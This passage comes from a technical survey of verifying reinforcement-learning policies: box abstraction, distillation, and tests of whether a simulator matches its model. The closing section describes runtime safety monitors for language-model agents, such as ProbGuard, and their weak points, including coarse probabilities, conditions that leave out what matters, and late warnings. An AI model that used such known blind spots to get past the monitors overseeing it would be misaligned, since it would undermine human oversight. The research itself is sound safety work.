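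Smaller boxes can remove the loop. If each box covers a velocity range of less than 0.00106, the car always moves to a lower range. Halving the velocity range five times makes the boxes small enough.

The usual procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, first tests whether a counterexample is real and refines the abstraction only if it is spurious. Trainify skips this test because the concrete starting state behind a counterexample is hard to identify. Instead, it always splits the boxes where the property failed, trains the network further on the new boxes, and checks again. This makes some sense, because more training may correct a real fault in the policy and smaller boxes may remove a spurious counterexample, but it requires extra rounds of training and checking.

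Splitting every variable of an n-variable box in half would give 2ⁿ new boxes, so Trainify splits only the variables that the property mentions. For the hilltop property, that is the position, and splitting it would never remove the loop in the example above. However narrow the position range is, a car at the left edge of the range with velocity 0 stays there, a faster car keeps a positive velocity, and the enclosing box includes both. Trainify proved the property in the experiments, so presumably its initial velocity ranges were fine enough or the policy's actions avoided such loops.

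Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on 16 combinations of network and property across six control tasks, and it proved the property every time. They also trained networks of the same sizes in the ordinary way and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a tool for neural network controllers. It proved 8 properties, was inconclusive on 2, and didn't support the other 6. Test runs violated the property in 3 of the 8 unproved cases, so at least those policies were faulty. For the other 5, the comparison shows only that Verisig couldn't check the property.

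Trainify's checking time depends little on network size. When the two hidden layers of the Mountain Car network grew from 16 to 200 units each, Trainify's average checking time for the hilltop property rose from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to more than an hour. Training on boxes also had little effect on performance. In ten comparisons of average reward, Trainify's policies did slightly better in four, equally well in four and slightly worse in two.

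Predicate abstraction defines abstract states by conditions instead of boxes. The developer chooses a list of conditions, and each abstract state contains all the states in which the same conditions hold. For the taxi, the conditions might be "there is enough fuel to reach the gas station" and "a passenger is on board", which give at most four abstract states. A few well-chosen conditions can replace many boxes. But the network's inputs are still exact values, so a solver has to compute which actions the network can choose in any of the states where a given combination of conditions holds.

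### Learning an abstraction from samples

Bacci and Parker and both papers on boxes rely on equations, and many gym environments offer only `reset` and `step`. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, developed a method for this case. They run a trained policy in the environment, record what happens, and use the recordings to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code. The training produces:

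- a finite MDP, called the latent model, which a tool such as Storm can check;
- a function φ that assigns each state of the environment to a state of the latent model;
- a function ψ that turns an action of the latent model into an action of the environment, given the current state;
- a new policy for the latent model, distilled from the original one.

The distilled policy can run in both models. In the environment, φ translates the current state, the policy picks an action, and ψ translates the action back. φ only has to leave details out, whereas COOL-MC's state map may have to fill in missing ones.

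#### What the guarantee measures

The latent model may still merge states that behave differently, so Delgrange and colleagues measure the resulting error. For each state the distilled policy visits, they apply φ to the environment's distribution over next states and compare the result with the latent model's distribution. The transition loss, L, is the average total variation distance between the two.

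In the robot example, a latent model with a fall probability of 0.02 is off by 0.02 on dry floor and by 0.18 on wet floor. With nine in ten steps on dry floor, the loss is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036. The loss stays at 0.036 however much data the developer collects, so it shows the error from merging dry and wet floor, which a margin of error around the 0.02 estimate would not. For the policy that takes the shortcut, the same latent model has a loss of 0.172, so the developer has to measure the loss on runs of the policy being checked.

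The loss limits how far the results in the two models can differ. Take the probability of reaching a goal, discounted by γ per step. Let D be the average difference between the two models' values over the states that the policy visits in the long run. In each step, the mismatch between the distributions adds at most γL on average. The remaining difference comes from the next state, where it is again D on average but discounted by γ. So D ≤ γL + γD, which gives

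D ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

This is the bound from the simulation lemma with an average error in place of the largest one. An average is much easier to estimate from samples because rarely visited states hardly affect it. Delgrange and colleagues prove such bounds for rewards and reachability, and also bound the bisimulation distance between the two models. They give procedures for estimating the losses and the bounds from samples to within a chosen error, at a chosen confidence level.

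The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the environment must be ergodic, which means roughly that every policy keeps returning to all the states it can reach. Episodic tasks meet this condition because they restart after each episode. Second, rewards must lie within a known range. Third, φ must preserve labels, so that a failure state never shares a latent state with a safe one. Delgrange and colleagues say their construction can ensure this third condition.

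#### Where the guarantee is weak

An average over all visited states can hide a large error at the start of an episode, where a developer usually wants the result. With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is 0.099, as in the earlier example, but it applies only to the average difference. If episodes last 50 steps, the starting state accounts for one visit in 50, so the difference there could in principle be 50 times as large, which makes the bound useless. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 at the start, L would have to be about 0.00002.

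Estimating such a small loss is difficult. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an average to within 0.001 with 95% confidence can take about 1.8 million independent samples. A continuous simulator also rarely visits the same state twice, so there is usually only one sampled successor per state, which is too few to reveal the distribution. One workaround is to average 1 − q, where q is the probability that the latent model gave to the successor that occurred. The expected value of this average is at least L, but it can be far above L. If the environment chooses between two successors with equal probability and the latent model does the same, L is 0, but the average is 0.5.

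The guarantee also covers only the distilled policy. Someone who checks the latent model and then deploys the original network has proven nothing about that network, even if the two policies nearly always agree.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in what the developer has to know about the environment and in which policy the result covers.

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Policy that the result covers | Result |
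|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | Equations, and the probabilities of faults | The trained network | Upper bound on failure within a few steps |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Equations | The trained network, with random actions | Upper bound on failure within a few steps |
| Jin and colleagues, 2021 | Equations, which may have a bounded error | A network trained on boxes | Proof for all paths, or a possible violation |
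| Jin and colleagues, 2022 | Equations | A network trained on boxes and refined | Proof for all paths, or further refinement |
| Delgrange and colleagues, 2021 | Samples | A distilled policy | Bound on the average difference, with a confidence level |

For a physics task with published equations, a developer who wants to keep an existing network could use Bacci and Parker's method if a proof covering only a few steps is enough. If retraining is acceptable, training on boxes gives proofs without a step limit. For an Atari game or a simulator whose code is too complicated to turn into equations, only the sample-based approach is available, and its guarantee is the weakest of the three.

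These methods are now four to six years old, and the problem of scale remains. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks of a single decision from checks of behaviour over many steps. The most mature tools check single decisions. They might test whether a robot's network ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor reading within a given range of noise. Such a check requires no model of the environment, so the correspondence problem doesn't arise, but it can't show whether the robot eventually collides with something.

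Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck in verifying behaviour over many steps, and note that the field has no standard benchmarks. Exact analysis can be slow even for single decisions. In one aircraft collision-avoidance task, computing the complete set of inputs that lead to an unsafe action took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods found about 90% of the set in 13 seconds or less.

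The survey also rates methods by "RL readiness", meaning whether they apply directly to a trained policy or need substantial abstraction or reformulation first. It doesn't rate the methods in the table above, but by its criterion Bacci and Parker's methods come closest to being ready. They work on an existing network, although someone still has to supply the equations. Distillation and training on boxes both replace the developer's original policy.

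An abstraction of a recurrent policy's internal memory can also include memory states that no real sequence of observations could produce, and these can cause spurious counterexamples. Most methods in the survey also assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated. Marzari and colleagues list the case where neither holds as an open problem, and ask whether a guarantee should apply to one environment or to a whole set of possible ones. The error margin that Jin and colleagues added to their boxes in 2021 is a small example of a guarantee for a whole set, because one proof covers every simulator within that margin.

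## How can the correspondence be tested when it cannot be proved?

A proof with an error margin is useful only if someone can check whether the simulator is within that margin. This is hard when the simulator is a large program that offers only `reset` and `step`, and an engineer has written the verification model by hand. A developer can still run the simulator and look for disagreements with the model. The main ways are to compare success rates, replay recorded transitions in the model, count next states, compare whole trajectories, learn a second model from recordings, or check the model's assumptions while the system operates. Any of these can show that the simulator and the model differ, but passing all of them doesn't prove that they agree.

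### Comparing success rates

The simplest test is to run the policy for fresh episodes in the simulator and compare its success rate with the probability Storm computes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 episodes are enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Suppose Storm computes a success probability of 0.86. If the policy succeeds in 590 of the 738 episodes, its true rate in the simulator is probably between 0.75 and 0.85, so the models disagree. If it succeeds in 627, the true rate is probably between 0.80 and 0.90, so the models may agree or may be several percentage points apart. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many episodes.

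As the Frozen Lake figures showed, the comparison is only fair without exploration and with the same step limit on both sides.

Even a perfect match can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a lift drops a delivery robot in corridor A or corridor B, and the verification model has the two corridors' success probabilities the wrong way round:

| | Verification model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success from corridor A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
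| Success from corridor B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Old policy, 50% of trips through A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New policy, 90% of trips through A | 0.88 | 0.72 |

A million episodes with the old policy would not reveal the mistake. The developer then looks for a better policy, and one that uses corridor A more often scores higher in the verification model. Storm calculates an improvement of 8 percentage points, but the policy performs 8 points worse in the simulator. This is a general risk of using a model to improve a policy, because the search tends to favour states where the model is too optimistic.

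### The racing car

The same comparison works between a model and hardware. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale car through hallways using distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner. They trained and verified the networks on the same equations, so any unexpected behavior had to come from the real car or hallway.

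An earlier version of Verisig, the verification tool in the Trainify comparison, tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second drive around a corner. It succeeded for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 laser rays. Each of the twelve then drove the car ten times in a real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. When a ray hits a reflective surface, the scanner often reports that nothing is there. The table shows the total number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

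| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with the DDPG algorithm | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with the TD3 algorithm | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

In the uncovered hallway, one verified network was safe in none of its ten runs and another in only two. Even in the covered hallway, verified networks crashed six times. The proof ruled out any crash, so one crash shows that the model and the hallway differ.

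Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. Their numbers give little support for this, because the unverified networks did about as well there (90% against 91%). The covered runs do show that the model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects the laser. In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of safety than verification was. The difficulty of the proof was also informative. Verisig had to divide the starting positions into strips of 0.2 centimetres for the two DDPG networks it verified, both of which did badly in the uncovered hallway, while strips of 0.5 centimetres were enough for the five TD3 networks.

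With only ten runs per network, a network that was safe in all ten could still crash in up to a quarter of its drives, so only large differences between networks are meaningful.

The recorded scans were missing several rays near the corner, which revealed a fault in the model that the crash counts alone could not identify. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays there in simulation, four networks had safe rates of 24%, 51%, 75% and 83%. On hardware, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten uncovered runs. The main error was therefore in the state map, which computed the expected scan at each position, and the equations for the car's motion may have been correct. Even after finding the fault, the researchers could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

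### Replaying recorded transitions

A developer can use recordings more systematically by checking every step against the verification model:

1. Run the policy in the simulator and record the state, the action and the next state at each step.
2. Translate both states into states of the verification model.
3. Look up whether the model makes the action available in the first state and gives the second a positive probability.

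If the model gives even one recorded step a probability of zero, then the model or the translation is wrong, and the model is not an over-approximation of the simulator. That step also shows the state where the problem is. But a model that allows every transition would pass this test on any recording.

The second step needs a function that runs in the opposite direction from the state map, and this function can have its own errors. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes the same difficulty in inferring models from a system's behaviour. Errors in a handwritten translation are hard to debug and may appear only as non-determinism, where the same state and action seem to lead to different results. This symptom is easy to miss in a probabilistic model because different results are normal there.

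The developer can also measure how probable the recorded steps are under the model, for example by averaging −ln p, where p is the model's probability for each step. In the four-state sepsis model, the PRISM command leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3. The average is about 0.61 if the simulator uses the same probabilities, 0.78 if it uses 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.36 if it always goes to state 1, so a value that is too low is also a warning. An average over many states can hide errors that cancel out, just as a success rate can.

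Replay doesn't show which program is at fault. The training environment can be wrong, though engineers tend to suspect the formal model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) wrote a formal model of a car on a highway and proved that it never collides on a single lane, however long the trip. In the process, they found inconsistencies between the task's written specification and the simulator supplied with it, highway-env. They tried to fix these inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems in the training environment.

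### Counting next states

To look for errors in the probabilities, the developer can group the recorded steps by state and action and compare the frequency of each next state with the model's probability for it. For the delivery robot, 738 episodes with the old policy include about 369 trips through each corridor. The measured success rate for each corridor is accurate to about 0.07, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.2.

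Testing many states at once takes more data per state. The taxi policy's chain from the first section has 252 states, and at 95% confidence for each, about a dozen could fail the test by chance. For 95% confidence in all of them together, each state needs 1,844 visits instead of 738, assuming it has at most two next states. With an error of 0.05 per step, the earlier bound on accumulated errors also guarantees nothing over a long episode. The test is good at locating large errors, but ruling out small ones takes enormous amounts of data.

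Most of that data would come from states that the policy visits often. If the policy reaches a state in one episode out of 1,000, collecting 1,844 visits to it takes about 1.8 million episodes. An error in that state may not matter much for the current policy. It can change the overall success probability by at most 0.001, because the models behave alike in every episode that avoids the state. But the error can matter a lot if the verified crash probability is one in 100,000, or if the next policy visits that state in every episode.

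#### When the simulator cannot start in a chosen state

If the developer could put the simulator into a chosen state and return it there after each call to `step`, 1,844 calls would be enough. The gym interface has no method for setting the state. Some simulators let the user copy or overwrite their internal state, but if the simulator is opaque, the developer has to reach the chosen state by playing.

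Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, show one way to do this in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program searches for a sequence of actions that completes the level, and backtracks whenever Mario dies. The search also reveals boundary states, where Mario can still survive but one wrong action can make his death unavoidable. Each test replays the actions up to a boundary state, then lets the trained agent take over. A good agent may rarely reach these states by itself, so ordinary episodes would hardly test how it acts in them.

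Replaying actions works less well when the simulator is random. If each step goes as recorded with probability 0.9, a sequence of 50 actions reaches the intended state about once in 200 attempts. Fixing the random seed can make every attempt succeed, but then the next step also has the same outcome each time, so the developer would have to change the seed after reaching the state to see other outcomes.

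Tappler and colleagues also calculate how often to repeat an action in order to see its rarer outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c takes

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, or 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. The paper presents this as enough to observe all possible next states, but it only covers one outcome at a time. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions show all ten only about 30% of the time.

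### Comparing whole trajectories

A simulator with continuous positions and speeds hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so there may be no repeat visits to count. Engineers who build cars and power systems use a related technique, conformance testing, which measures how far apart the outputs of two systems are over time. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), a program gives the model and the implementation the same starting conditions and inputs, and searches for the combination that makes their outputs differ most. This search can find mismatches that ordinary runs miss, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

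Two runs of identical systems can differ if the systems are random. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) therefore study the distribution of distances between trajectories and estimate it with conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the developer runs 99 independent pairs of trajectories and measures the largest distance within each pair. The largest distance in a new pair exceeds the 95th smallest of these values with probability at most 5%. Suppose that value is 0.2 metres, and the robot in the model always stays at least 0.5 metres from the wall. The robot in the simulator then stays at least 0.3 metres away with probability at least 95%. This is a useful way to carry a result from the model to the simulator, but showing that crashes are much rarer than 5% would take far more pairs.

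In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2020) compare requirements instead of trajectories, using a statistical test for whether two systems satisfy the same set of requirements with approximately equal probability. In one case, they compare the start-up time in a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain. For someone who cares about one requirement, this is more direct than measuring the distance between trajectories, but the result covers only the requirements tested.

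Recent work estimates the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator as a function of the state and the input. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a neural network to bound this gap, with guarantees that include states without data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to simulators with randomness. It treats the simulator as the model plus a bounded disturbance and designs a controller that tolerates the disturbance, so the requirement holds in the simulator with high confidence. The paper demonstrates this on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot.

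A gap function could replace the guessed error margin in a proof based on boxes. But a finite sample can bound the gap at unseen states only if there is a limit on how sharply the gap changes between sampled states. Such a limit is plausible for a pendulum, but less so for a simulator where collisions or game rules change the state abruptly.

### Learning a second model from recordings

A developer can also have a program infer a model from the simulator's behaviour and compare it with the handwritten one. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) learned finite MDPs for four gym tasks. For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes of a trained agent, grouped similar states into clusters, and ran an algorithm that learns an MDP from the clustered recordings, splitting a cluster when what happens next depends on how the agent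 reached it. PRISM then computed the policy most likely to succeed in the learned MDP. They ran this policy in the gym environment, added the new recordings, and repeated this for 15 or 25 rounds of 50 episodes.

| Task | States in the learned MDP | Episodes that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part pendulum | 472 | 42% within 100 steps, 82% within 130 |
| Lunar Lander: land a rocket | 1,122 | 81% |
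| Mountain Car: drive up a hill | 363 | 42% |
| Cartpole: balance a pole | 213 | 88% |

The Mountain Car figure probably refers to a stricter target than reaching the hilltop. The average episode took about 136 steps. If 58% of the episodes had failed by reaching the 200-step limit, the others would have averaged 48 steps, which is implausibly fast.

These models are small and clearly capture something about the tasks. But the results give only the success rates in gym, not the probabilities that PRISM computed for the same policies, so they don't show how accurate the models' predictions are. The success rates also depended heavily on the choice of features. The table's results for Acrobot and Lunar Lander use features that the researchers chose by hand. With automatically chosen features, the rates fell to 4% within 100 steps for Acrobot and 35% for Lunar Lander.

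While running a policy in gym, Tappler and colleagues often could not tell which state of the learned MDP matched the current situation. Their program therefore kept track of up to four candidate states, weighted them by distance, and picked actions at random according to the weights. This meant that the policy that ran in gym used randomness and memory, which the policy computed by PRISM did not.

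Learned models can also show which situations a test has covered. Muškardin points out that most practitioners test a policy by running it in its training environment, which gives no measure of coverage and hardly tests what happens when the agent leaves its usual path. A later version of the 2023 study, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), uses the learned states to guide tests of pairs of agents and reports significant differences in how often they failed.

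### Checking the model's assumptions during operation

All the tests so far take place before anyone uses the policy. A runtime monitor continues the comparison afterwards. Fulton and Platzer proposed such a method in 2018 for reinforcement learning with a proven safety model, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises it. The model alternates between a control decision and a stretch of physical motion, and the proof shows that the system stays safe through any number of such rounds. Two monitors connect the proof to the running system:

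- The controller monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. For a car that can accelerate or brake, it allows acceleration only if the proof's condition for safe acceleration holds.
- The model monitor checks each observed change of state against the model. As long as every change fits, the proof applies to what has happened so far.

The model monitor avoids the problem of rarely visited states, because it checks exactly the states that the system reaches. But it may detect a mismatch too late. Suppose the model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s². A car at 20 m/s then stops within 40 metres, so the controller monitor may let the car keep that speed until it is 50 metres from an obstacle. On ice, the brakes slow the car by only 2 m/s², and it needs 100 metres to stop. The model monitor detects the mismatch within a fraction of a second of braking, but the car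 can no longer stop in time.

Probabilities are harder to monitor, since a single unlikely step doesn't contradict the model. If the model gives a sensor a 1% chance of failing in each step, the probability of five or more failures in 100 steps is about 0.3%, so observing that many is good reason for an alarm. But a monitor that applies this rule to 1,000 separate stretches of 100 steps will raise about three false alarms even if the model is correct.

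### Models learned from the traces of language-model agents

Agents built on language models rarely come with a formal model, so several researchers learn one from records of the agents' behaviour. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) use predicate abstraction, defining states by conditions that an expert chooses, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". They then estimate a Markov chain's transition probabilities from counts in the records. While the agent works, PRISM uses the agent's current state to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent.

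In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while preserving 80% of task completion. The strictest setting, which stopped the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. Wang and Wei also tested the method on the driving software Apollo, which doesn't use a language model. The monitor gave a warning before every violation, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead at two of the three thresholds.

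The learned probabilities are less certain than these results might suggest. Wang and Wei add one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible, so that unseen transitions are not treated as impossible. If a state has two possible successors and appears eight times in the traces, always followed by the same one, the other still gets a probability of 1/10.

Wang and Wei also give a formula for how many visits each state needs before the computed safety probability is reliable. It includes a factor for how much small errors in single steps can grow over a whole run. In driving, where the state often stays the same for a long time, this factor is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. The formula squares it, so keeping the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires at least 10¹⁶ visits to every state at the low end of that range and at least 10¹⁸ at the high end. Wang and Wei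 settled for a weaker guarantee in this domain and used 30 traces per scenario, which they acknowledge is well below what certification needs. Their driving results are therefore evidence that the warnings are useful, but the probabilities behind the warnings are still rough estimates.

The expert's conditions can also leave out something important. One example is the rule that an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the conditions don't include how long the agent has been away, the chain gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. The chain also describes the agent and its surroundings together, so changing the agent's prompt or language model requires new traces.

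*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a simpler kind of model that records which steps directly follow each other in an agent's traces. It takes milliseconds to build and can predict failures early enough to stop a run. A transition missing from such a model may be a sign of trouble, or it may just be rare.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes another approach, in which engineers write the verification model in advance and allow the language model any possible answer at each point. A safety proof then needs no assumptions about the language model's behaviour, provided the handwritten part includes everything that the tools and the surroundings can do. Engineers can test that part by replaying recorded runs. Because any answer is allowed, many of the counterexamples may be spurious.
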